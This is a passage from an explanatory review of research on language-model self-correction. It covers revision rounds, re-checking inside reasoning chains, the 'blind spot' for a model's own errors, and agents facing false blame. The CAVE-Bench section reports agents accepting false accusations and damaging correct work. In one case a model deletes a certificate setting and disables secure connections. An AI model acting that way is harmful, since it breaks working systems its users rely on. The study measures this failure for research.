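A model that can use a search engine to revise its answer can also use one to write its first answer, so a fair test should allow both. Gou and colleagues compared CRITIC with ReAct, a method that searches while it works out its first answer, and CRITIC scored 8.2 points higher on average with ChatGPT. They also tested whether critiques did more than give the model another try. The oracle version of CRITIC scored higher on exact match than a method that wrote new answers from scratch and used the answer key to pick the best, by 3.3 points with ChatGPT and 4.5 with text-davinci-003. On TriviaQA, however, ChatGPT did slightly worse with critiques.

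CRITIC also reduced toxic text. Without revision, 19.2% of prompts led ChatGPT to write at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts. That share fell to 4.0% when an outside scoring service provided the feedback, but rose to 22.3% when ChatGPT scored its own text. The same service graded the final texts, so ChatGPT was revising with feedback from the score used to evaluate the result.

### Later reviews of the evidence

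The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* applied similar tests to the wider literature. It found that RCI and Reflexion had used the correct answers, and that Self-Refine and Constitutional AI had started from weak first prompts. Some of Self-Refine's first prompts contained worked examples with the wrong labels. The survey concluded that no major study had shown that prompting a model to critique itself improved its best first answers on general tasks. Models could usually revise well when they had reliable feedback, but they could not produce that feedback themselves.

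The survey makes an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, when asked for politicians born in New York, a model using Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) checks each name on its list with a separate question. The survey also predicted that self-correction would suit the Game of 24, but DeepSeek-R1 later did much worse on that puzzle after a round of Self-Refine.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. It tested 11 correction methods on seven benchmarks, with about 100 questions from each, and averaged the results over many models. Self-Refine raised the average on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 75.1% to 81.8%, and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, from 18.6% to 40.7%.

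The GPQA result needs some caution because the first answers scored below 25%, the score expected from random guessing among the test's usual four options. Unless the researchers removed the options, many first replies probably failed for reasons such as an unreadable final answer, and a second reply would fix some of those failures without better reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning could explain the GSM8K result without any revision. Asking the model for it in the first answer gave 92.0%, compared with 92.2% for CoVe and 91.7% for Self-Refine. Reflexion lost between 10 and 19 points on five of six benchmarks without outside tools, and improved on all six with them.

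Tie and colleagues also measured repair and damage rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using CoVe and RARR, a method that looks up evidence. Putting these rates and Claude's first-answer accuracy into the accuracy rule gives the following predictions:

| Benchmark | Right before | CoVe: repair / damage | Predicted change | RARR: repair / damage | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% / 8.1% | +18.8 | 30.7% / 5.5% | +19.0 |
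| AQUA (algebra) | 81.3% | 36.0% / 8.0% | +0.2 | 49.3% / 4.3% | +5.7 |
| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 52.1% / 6.7% | +0.2 | 51.3% / 4.5% | +2.0 |

The share of wrong answers that CoVe corrected was four to eight times the share of right answers that it made wrong. On the two benchmarks where Claude already did well, there are so many more right answers than wrong ones that CoVe only fixes about as many answers as it breaks. These estimates are rough because the revised answers came from several models, not just Claude.

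*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) combines revision with voting. A model writes eight solutions, rewrites, critiques and corrects each one four times, and returns the most common final answer. Across the rounds, the vote changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Corrections to individual solutions were much less reliable, and for some models they did more harm than good. Voting helps because a mistake introduced into one solution rarely appears in most of the others.

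On 500 competition problems, this method beat a plain vote among eight answers for all four models tested. The gain was 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 28.6 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The smaller model still gained 26.2 points without the critique step, so most of its gain did not come from criticism. The comparison also gives both methods the same number of solutions, but not the same amount of computation. Refinement calls the model 104 times per question, and the vote calls it 8 times. If eight solutions take eight times as much computation as one, the paper's estimates imply that refinement uses roughly 6 to 34 times as much as the vote. The result therefore doesn't overturn Mirzaei's finding that no prompting method reliably beat self-consistency at equal computation.

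### Results with 2026 models

The best models now change very few right answers to wrong ones, so a round of self-critique is less risky than it was in 2023. The clearest evidence is in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, which tested five recent models without tools or labels. One of its benchmarks, SAT, asks for true or false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. These values can be very hard to find, but they can be checked by going through the clauses. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions. The repair and damage rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

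| Benchmark and model | Right before | Right after | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BBEH open questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| BBEH open questions, DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% | 47.0% | 22% | 7% |
| BBEH open questions, Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
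| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, revision worked as the survey had hoped it would on checkable tasks. The models corrected most of their errors, except Mistral Large, which corrected half, and they almost never made a correct answer wrong. Gemini 3 Pro also almost never made a correct answer wrong on the open BBEH questions, but it corrected only one error in eleven. Liu and Meng likewise found that the models that revision did not hurt very rarely made correct answers wrong.

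Neither of the table's gains on Humanity's Last Exam was statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept only 23% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones, so its second answer was not far from a fresh guess. Its score rose only because it had so few right answers to lose.

Within BBEH, revision helped most on the subtasks that two other language models had rated as easy to verify or as needing a lot of reasoning. It did little or nothing for tasks such as recommending films, which those models rated low on both. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with revision in the word game Codenames, where many clues are acceptable, because it replaced its clue in about 99% of turns. The study did not compare revision with generating several independent answers, which may be a better use of the extra calls even on SAT, where revision produced large gains.

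Some of the disagreement between studies may come from grading. Chen and colleagues ran the same models on the same tasks with two sets of prompts. With one set, revised replies often hit the length limit before giving a final answer, and revision appeared to do harm. With the other, the missing or unreadable answers were mostly in the first replies, and revision appeared to help. When both replies had a readable answer, accuracy changed little with either set.

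Revision still often lowers accuracy in open models. In Zhang's tests, revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions in BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Zhang also tried a realistic substitute for the answer key, a small classifier that uses signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer to decide whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. On the causal test, however, revising every answer would have raised another model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while with the classifier it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory because the records don't rule out that the test data was used in tuning it.

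## Re-checking an answer inside one long chain of reasoning

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Their chains often contain sentences such as "Wait, let me double-check", followed by a second calculation. This resembles a revision round, but it happens before the model gives its answer.

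### The same problem solved both ways

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. The task is to count the ways to arrange three different mathematics books and five different English books on a shelf, keeping each subject together. There are 2 ways to order the two blocks, 6 ways to arrange the mathematics books and 120 ways to arrange the English books, so the answer is 2 × 6 × 120 = 1,440. The model started with the two blocks. After a "Wait", it gave the mathematics block 6 possible positions, calculated 6 × 6 × 120 = 4,320, and added "Yes, that's correct."

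The multiplication is right, but four of those six positions would split up the English books. To find the mistake inside the chain, the model would have to check an earlier line against the question while its own approval of the result is still in its context.

In a revision round, a program would copy the finished answer, which counts 6 positions and gets 4,320 arrangements, into a new prompt with the question and a request for criticism. The rewrite would give 1,440 if the critique correctly noted that only the two end positions keep the English books together, but a poor critique would repeat the multiplication and approve the answer.

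| | One long chain | Separate revision rounds |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | The question and everything it has written, including false starts | The question, the finished answer and any critique |
| When it commits to an answer | Once, after the reasoning ends | At the end of every round |
| What happens to the working | It stays in view | The program usually discards it |
| Who decides to stop | The model, up to a length limit | Usually an outside program, which may count rounds or look for a stop signal |
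| What training usually rewards | A correct answer within the length limit | Nothing specific, unless developers train the model on rounds |
| Main cost | A single text that becomes slower to extend as it grows | Extra calls, which may repeat work already done |

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Cache* that a model usually earns a reward only if it finishes within the training length limit, so it learns to finish early. Almost all the chains they collected from Qwen3-4B-Instruct ended within 16,000 tokens. An outside program can start another round even if the model would have stopped.

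Later rounds tend to be shorter than the first answer. *Double-Checker* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained to criticise and refine its answers used an average of 13,500 tokens for its first answer to a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The next three rounds averaged 4,600, 3,600 and 3,100 tokens, so together they used a little less than a second attempt from scratch would.

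### How often a re-check changes the answer

The most detailed study of re-checking is *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). It collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model read each chain and listed every line that gave a candidate answer, meaning an answer to the question or a result one trivial step away from it. This model didn't have to solve the problem or judge the answer. People who checked 426 of these candidates accepted about 94%.

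Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Some turned a right answer into a wrong one. *Know When to Stop* (2026) calls it "answer drift" when a chain reaches the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one.

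The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8 to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points to accuracy. The averages in the paper's appendix imply a somewhat lower share of tokens, 15 to 41%. The table shows five of the eight models, and its last two columns are calculated from the appendix averages.

| Model | First candidate right | Final answer right | Tokens after first candidate | Net share of errors removed |
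|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 15% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 21% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 29% | 19% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 41% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 30% | 14% |

Re-checking looks better in the last column than the 2% figure suggests. Most candidates are already right, so most reflections have nothing to repair, and a chain may contain several reflections on the same answer. Qwen3-8B's final answers had about a fifth fewer errors than its first candidates. But the reflections took almost a third of its tokens, and the models did not use those tokens where they were most needed. Magistral-Small produced about nine candidates per solution on MATH500, the easiest of the five sets, and only about four on the AIME problems.

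Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, which reduced token use by 29.9% and accuracy by 3.8 points. They then trained a small classifier to predict from the question whether re-checking might help, and let the model continue to a third candidate on those questions. This reduced token use by 24.5% and accuracy by 2.9 points.

Liu, Shen and colleagues removed re-checks more selectively. They targeted "self-affirmation reflections", which merely approve earlier work and usually follow correct steps, unlike the re-check in the bookshelf example. The first word of these reflections, often "Wait", tends to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections, so they blocked "Wait" whenever its probability was low. This shortened outputs by 8.4 to 18.7% across five models, with nearly the same accuracy.

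### Why training on re-checks helps

Training on chains with many re-checks makes models more accurate, which is surprising if the re-checks change so little. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took correct solutions by Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each chain after its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to its sixth, and had the original model write a final answer from there. They then trained two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the results. Each version of the training data had 28 million tokens, so the version with six candidates per chain covered about half as many questions as the version with one.

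Training on Qwen3-8B solutions with six candidate answers gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and better re-checking for 0.3. With the DeepSeek-R1 solutions, the gain was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from first answers. The trained models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of re-checking per solution, so they had learned to re-check more even though it added little accuracy. Kang and colleagues suggest that a chain with more re-checks shows the model more ways to solve the same problem.

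Most of the re-checks in those examples confirmed a right answer, so the models might have learned to confirm because they saw few corrections. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. The researchers varied the share of training solutions that contained a successful correction from 0 to 100%. When a candidate answer was wrong, the chance that the next one was right stayed between 3.6 and 5.9% and did not tend to rise with that share.

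Reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for correct answers, had a similar effect. It raised the first-answer accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by 7.7 points but the gain from re-checking by only 0.1 points. However, *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) found the reverse with a model that answered questions about videos, reflected and answered again. Training changed reflection from harmful to useful, while initial accuracy stayed about the same.

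The accuracy rule suggests a reason. With a repair rate of 0.20 and a damage rate of 0.05, raising first-answer accuracy by one point raises final accuracy by only 0.75 points. This gain shrinks as the model gets better at repairing errors, so it has less to gain from avoiding them. Rewarding only improvement would be worse, because the model would receive more reward for fixing a mistake than for being right throughout.

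### Corrections before the first answer

Kang and colleagues start counting at the first candidate answer, so they miss any error the model corrects before that. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked at these earlier corrections in *ReasoningFlow*, using language models to label the steps in 1,260 chains and the links between them. The chains averaged 19.1 checks on a step partway through the reasoning and 6.1 checks on a finished answer.

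When a model explicitly replaced a step, the original had been right 64% of the time and the replacement was right 84% of the time. Replacements were also more likely to lead to a correct final answer (20% compared with 5%). Many mistakes did no harm even when uncorrected, because 79.6% of faulty steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. The labels are imperfect, as the best model scored 0.65 out of 1 for identifying links on a set that people had also annotated.

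Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, also counted checks on intermediate results and found that 85 to 95% only confirmed what the model had already written. This is compatible with the results of Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, who measured how good corrections were, not how often checks led to them. Long and colleagues also put changes of strategy in a separate category, which may include some of the most valuable corrections.

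A third replication is less favourable. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first complete solution in a chain with the later ones, leaving out cases where both were right. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, 15.5% of the remaining cases went from right to wrong and only 5.4% from wrong to right. Kang and colleagues had found a gain for the same model on the same competition, from 67.9% to 70.8%. The results may differ because a model can write a faulty second solution and still return to its first answer at the end, but the conflict remains unresolved.

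*REIN* (2026) reports results closer to Kang and colleagues'. A model trained to write a draft and then reflect on it corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong (0.9%). The repair rate was about twelve times the damage rate, well above the 3.3 times needed to break even. The model could also decline to answer, so these counts do not cover every outcome.

Re-checks miss errors partly because the calculations are often correct. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 67.1% of failed solutions contained no false equation. In those solutions, the model had misread the question or chosen the wrong plan, as in the bookshelf example, where 6 × 6 × 120 does equal 4,320. Most of the failures also had no correct opening steps worth keeping, so a retry was little more than starting over.

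Telling an ordinary model to reflect does even less. In a small pilot for *ReFlect* (2026), prompted reflection changed the approach in none of 60 runs with Llama and in one of 60 with a Qwen model, where it replaced one wrong answer with another.

The 2026 replications by Lee, Long, Jiang and their colleagues all used open models from 2025 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 may re-check their work more effectively.

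### When seeing earlier attempts should help

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, offer a theory of when a model should keep its failed attempts in its context. If a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8, an independent attempt succeeds with probability 0.8³⁰, or about once in 800 tries. This probability falls exponentially with the number of steps.

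Ruling out one failed solution hardly helps, because there are so many others. Ruling out its first wrong step is much more useful, because that eliminates every solution that begins the same way. In the bookshelf example, if a re-check shows only that 4,320 is wrong, the model may start again from the same six positions and make a different mistake later. If the re-check shows that the six positions are wrong, the model can avoid every solution that starts from them.

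Wolf and colleagues represent reflection as a signal that lowers a step's probability each time the model identifies that step as wrong. If reflection finds the earliest error often enough, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps and the number of options at each step. If reflection can't find errors in the first half of a solution until it has eliminated all those in the second half, the chance of choosing the right first step doesn't improve for 2^(*n*/2) attempts, where *n* is the number of steps. For 30 steps, that is 32,768 attempts.

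The argument should apply equally to one long chain and to a program that copies earlier attempts into a new prompt. But if the program passes on only the final answer, without the reasoning behind it, the model can't see which step went wrong.

### Longer chains and more rounds on the same budget

A group mainly at Meta compared the two procedures directly. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, whose first author is not the Madaan of Self-Refine, tested three methods:

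- one long chain;
- sequential refinement, which removes the reasoning from each reply and asks the model to improve the finished solution;
- Parallel-Distill-Refine, which writes several drafts independently, reduces them to a short summary or a few selected drafts, and uses this to write the next drafts or the final answer.

The experiments measured token use in two ways. The sequential budget counts the tokens that must be produced or read one after another to reach the final answer, so it approximates waiting time. The total budget also includes drafts written in parallel. With a sequential budget of 49,000 tokens, o3-mini scored 76.9% on AIME 2024 with one chain, 81.5% with sequential refinement and 86.7% with Parallel-Distill-Refine.

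The 9.8-point advantage of Parallel-Distill-Refine therefore comes from a comparison at equal waiting time, not equal computation. Measured by total tokens, sequential refinement was the most efficient method for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At 442,000 total tokens, the two kinds of refinement were nearly tied, at 90.4% and 90.6%, but the parallel version needed only 172,000 of those tokens in sequence.

The comparison with one chain is also unequal, because the researchers limited each o3-mini reply to 26,624 tokens, so a single chain could not have used all 49,000. The result shows that rounds can use tokens beyond that limit, but not that they would beat a chain that was free to continue.

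Accuracy depended heavily on what the summary contained. It dropped sharply when the researchers deliberately passed on only wrong drafts, more for o3-mini than for Gemini, and rose when they passed on only right ones. Asking for an error analysis before each rewrite improved o3-mini's sequential refinement by 1.3 points on AIME 2024 and 4.8 on AIME 2025, but made little consistent difference to Gemini.

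### Working past the length limit

Separate rounds help most clearly when a problem needs more reasoning than a model can usefully fit in one chain. In Wu and colleagues' Reasoning Cache method, the model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, discards the reasoning and starts again from the summary. The table compares this method with others on two mathematics competitions, using versions of Qwen3-4B. The methods with rounds had a budget of 192,000 tokens.

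| Method | HMMT, November 2025 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General model, one chain | 39.8% | 46.0% |
| General model, verifying and correcting its full response | 46.7% | 48.9% |
| General model, refining its full response | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| General model, restarting from summaries | 56.7% | 59.4% |
| Model trained to restart from summaries | 66.3% | 74.9% |
| Specialised reasoning model, one chain | 62.5% | 81.3% |

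The general model's single chain had only 16,000 tokens, so some of the improvement comes from extra computation. But the three untrained methods that used rounds had equal budgets, and among them summaries did best. Summaries keep the prompt short and leave out distracting detail. Very short summaries, such as the answer alone, did worse, as the theory would suggest. Rounds are not always better, since the specialised reasoning model did best on AIME with a single chain.

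Wu and colleagues also collected problems that the general model had failed in all 256 independent attempts. With summaries and a budget of 256,000 tokens per run, it solved about 20% of them at least once in 16 runs. Each run had 16 passes, for a total of 256, so the number of tries was about the same. But the researchers had chosen these problems because the first 256 attempts failed, and another 256 independent attempts might have solved a few by luck.

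A strict output limit can also cut off a chain before it reaches an answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) describes a system that passes unfinished reasoning to a separate call, which extracts an answer. Further rounds use the previous answer as a hint, and the process stops when two consecutive answers match. On GSM8K, this happened within three rounds for 98% of the questions that needed the process. Matching answers are a convenient stopping rule but weak evidence of correctness, since a model that tends to confirm its answers will also confirm wrong ones.

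### A fresh reading and new evidence

A new prompt might also help the model judge its answer more critically, because the prompt leaves out the reasoning that led to that answer. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested this by planting 150 errors in 30 documents and programs. The model found errors more accurately in a new session that contained only the finished text than in the session that had produced it. A second review in the original session did not help.

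The advantage has since become doubtful. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalysed the data without one run of uncertain origin. The new session scored 28.6% and the original one 27.1% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper also cites a follow-up experiment in which a second round of review made results worse and increased false alarms by 62%.

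Models also often confirm their answers when they review them in a separate round. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), two models reviewed their own answers to mathematics and knowledge questions. The number of right answers, which ranged from about 280 to 415, changed by no more than five in any of the four comparisons. A new prompt alone does not seem to make a model much better at finding its errors.

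New evidence, such as a test result or a web page, is a better reason to revise an answer in separate rounds. A separate round isn't strictly necessary, because models that can use tools partway through a chain of reasoning can get evidence there. However, CRITIC's searches after the first answer worked better on average than ReAct's searches before it.

The evidence has to help the model find the fault. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on supplying trick questions that did not copy an existing psychological test. An automatic check identified the failed questions, and the model tried to explain each failure before replacing the question. The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. However, as in the experiments with oracle labels, the models replaced only the failures, so they could not replace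 a valid question with an invalid one.

Those figures imply that about 27% of the replacements succeeded, slightly more than the 23% of first attempts that did. Of the replacements that failed, 85.4% had the same kind of fault as the first attempt. Models marketed for their reasoning ability did no better than the others.

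## How models treat an error in their own answer and in someone else's

A model that approves its own wrong answer may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have the knowledge and not apply it. A different prompt might help in the second case, but it can't supply missing knowledge. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated the two cases by giving models the same error twice, once as their own words and once as the user's.

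### The same error in two places

A chat model receives a conversation as a single text, with markers separating the user's parts from the model's. An experimenter can write text into the model's part and let the model continue from there. In Tsui's simplest example, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted answer was 3. The model corrected the answer to 2 when the 3 was in the user's message, but ended its reply without correcting it when the 3 was in the model's part.

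Tsui used 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted a mistake, and 448 harder mathematics solutions with mistakes that language models had really made. The score for each placement is the share of cases in which the model still reached the right final answer. The "blind spot" compares the two scores:

blind spot = 1 − (score with the error in the model's own text) / (score with the error in the user's message)

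A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% in its own text has a blind spot of 75%, calculated as 1 − 20/80. Dividing the two rates allows for errors that the model can't correct wherever they appear.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, none using a reasoning mode. The table shows their average scores, including those from tests in which Tsui added one word after the error.

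| Where the error was | Trivial questions | GSM8K | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own text | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Own text, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Own text, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Own text, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

The models differed widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own text and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%.

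Most closed models don't let a user write the beginning of their reply, so Tsui could test only two of them, both from 2025 or earlier. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own text.

### What "Wait" implies about latent ability

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. The word gives no information about where the error is or what the right answer might be, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these errors, but normal generation did not trigger the correction. With "Wait", DeepSeek-V3's average score rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart.

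However, every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so the experiment can measure how often a model corrects errors but not how often it introduces them. A word that makes a model reconsider 1 + 1 = 3 might also make it abandon a correct answer to a harder question.

Planted errors may also be easier to correct than a model's own. Tsui collected errors that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in 4.3 to 10.8% of cases. This is a lower bound on their latent ability, since adding "Wait" might have led them to correct more errors, but it is far below the scores for planted errors.

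Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a stricter version of the test. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked it to audit that reasoning. They counted a correction only if the model explicitly rejected the claim. Qwen2.5-72B corrected the claim in 16.7% of 30 cases. Adding a second copy of the claim as a stored memory raised the rate to 70.0%, whereas adding one to the model's own reasoning raised it by only 6.7 points. Relabelling the claim as coming from outside significantly increased the correction rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

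But final answers hardly improved, because the models had often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong claim. So when models seem to miss an error, they may sometimes just be failing to mention it. That can't fully explain Tsui's result, which is based on final answers.

### Why a model approves its own answer

The simplest explanation for why a model misses its own errors is that it lacks the same knowledge when it checks an answer as when it wrote it. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will check its answer against the same wrong date. On factual questions, Song and colleagues found that the largest Qwen2 model got 41.5% right, and that filtering its answers by its own judgement changed this by less than one point. The explanation also fits the low correction rates for natural errors in Tsui's study. It doesn't fit the results for planted errors, because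 the same models could correct those errors when they appeared in a user's message.

A related explanation is that the generation-verification gap is small or absent, even for tasks that look easy to check. Song and colleagues tested Qwen2 models on 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, which can be checked by looking for repeated numbers. The largest model solved 8.8% of them, and selecting answers by its own judgement added 17 percentage points. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing.

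The gap also depends on which model wrote the answers. When Song and colleagues used different models as author and judge, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger author narrowed it, because better models make errors that are harder to detect. When they repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, possibly because the models settled on wrong answers to some questions.

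Another explanation is that a model is likely to agree with an answer already stated because the text after an answer usually agrees with it. This resembles anchoring, except that the model repeats a judgement instead of copying a draft. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city and then chose again. The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx", and some versions added advice from another model.

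Across all versions, the model changed its choice 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed its first answer and 32.5% when it did not. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Showing the answer also made the model overconfident by about 21 percentage points, though it added no new information. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model.

In an easy test about even numbers, researchers replaced the model's correct first answer with a wrong one. The model rejected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its original answer only 8.8% of the time when that was left in place. Simple copying therefore doesn't explain why the model tends to keep its own answers.

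Tsui found further evidence that authorship matters in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Tsui compared the activations when an error was in the model's own answer with those when it was in the user's message. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for a user's error raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while random shifts had almost no effect. The model scored 65.2% when the error really was in the user's message, so the shift closed less than half of the difference. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

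The last explanation is that models see few corrections in training. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in several training sets. The median example in ordinary instruction data contained none, while the medians in two large collections of reasoning chains were 30 and 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those collections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Most of this reduction came from the model correcting more errors in its own text, where its score on trivial questions rose from 13.6% to 61.9%. A small part is misleading because it came from the model getting worse at correcting errors in the user's message, where its score on the same questions fell from 79.7% to 67.8%.

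Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot, which also supports the training explanation. That explanation is harder to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' finding that adding successful corrections to the training data did not make models better at fixing their own wrong candidate answers. The results may differ because the errors were different. Training on corrections can teach a model to reconsider, which is enough to fix an error like 1 + 1 = 3 but not one the model doesn't know how to find.

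### A spectral theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation for the blind spot. They represent an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and use a matrix, *J*ₜ, to describe how a disturbance at one step affects the next. Multiplying these matrices gives an operator *F* for the whole text. Its spectral radius, *ρ*, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Repeatedly applying *F* makes disturbances die away if *ρ* is below 1 and makes some grow if *ρ* is above 1. Their main theorem is that the blind spot exists if and only if *ρ* ≥ 1.

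The theorem assumes that each *J*ₜ is bounded, that *F* has a single leading eigenvalue, and that the state at each token equals the previous token's state plus a smooth update. The last assumption doesn't describe standard transformers, which most language models use, because their updates run from layer to layer within each token. A fourth assumption, which limits the size of training updates, matters only for a separate result about reinforcement learning.

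The proof also treats the model's own error as a disturbance of its state, but a user's error as fixed text in the prompt. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are text in the prompt and only the label differs, so the theory assumes the asymmetry it is supposed to explain.

There is a more basic problem with the account of "Wait". According to a second theorem, a correction word of strength *κ*, between 0 and 1, works if and only if

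*κ* > (1 − *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*)

Whenever there is a blind spot, *ρ* is at least 1 and the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word with a positive strength should work. But the proof derives the opposite inequality, under which no word could work. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions match measured blind-spot rates to within 3.2%, but because the theory contradicts itself, the match is weak evidence for it.

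### Correct work under a false accusation

Models can also be too willing to change an answer. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with agents, which are models that can run commands and edit files. Its benchmark, CAVE-Bench, has 365 tasks in six domains. Each scored run starts from work known to be correct, which the agent has either just completed or inherited with a record of the reasons for it. A false claim that this work caused a later problem then appears in a message, file or project instruction.

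The agent can see evidence in favour of the work, but it can't reach the facts that would settle the matter, for example because they are on another company's system. It should leave the work alone and ask for those facts. Afterwards, a program replays a fixed set of events to check whether anything has broken.

In one task, an infrastructure leader blames a website's certificate setting for a mismatch. No replacement certificate exists, so deleting the setting would turn off secure connections. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this but deleted the setting anyway. Three other models kept it and asked the certificate provider to check.

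The table shows six of the fourteen models. A language model judged whether each agent at least partly accepted the blame. The damage figures come from the replay.

| Model | Accepted the blame | Damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

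Most of these models damaged the work more often than they accepted the blame. Claude Sonnet 5 cited the evidence for the existing work before changing anything in 93% of runs, but still caused damage in 8% of those runs. Having just completed and checked the work themselves did not help agents much. They used the evidence less well than they did with inherited work, though average harm was about one point lower.

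The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues suggests how the same model can be both stubborn and easily swayed. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer and another model's advice contradicted it, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as much as probability theory would justify. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep the answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take its confidence to 37%, and it would switch. Showing the model its first answer offset some of this effect, reducing switches after contrary advice from 85.0% to 39.2%.

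### Asking a reviewer for a fix

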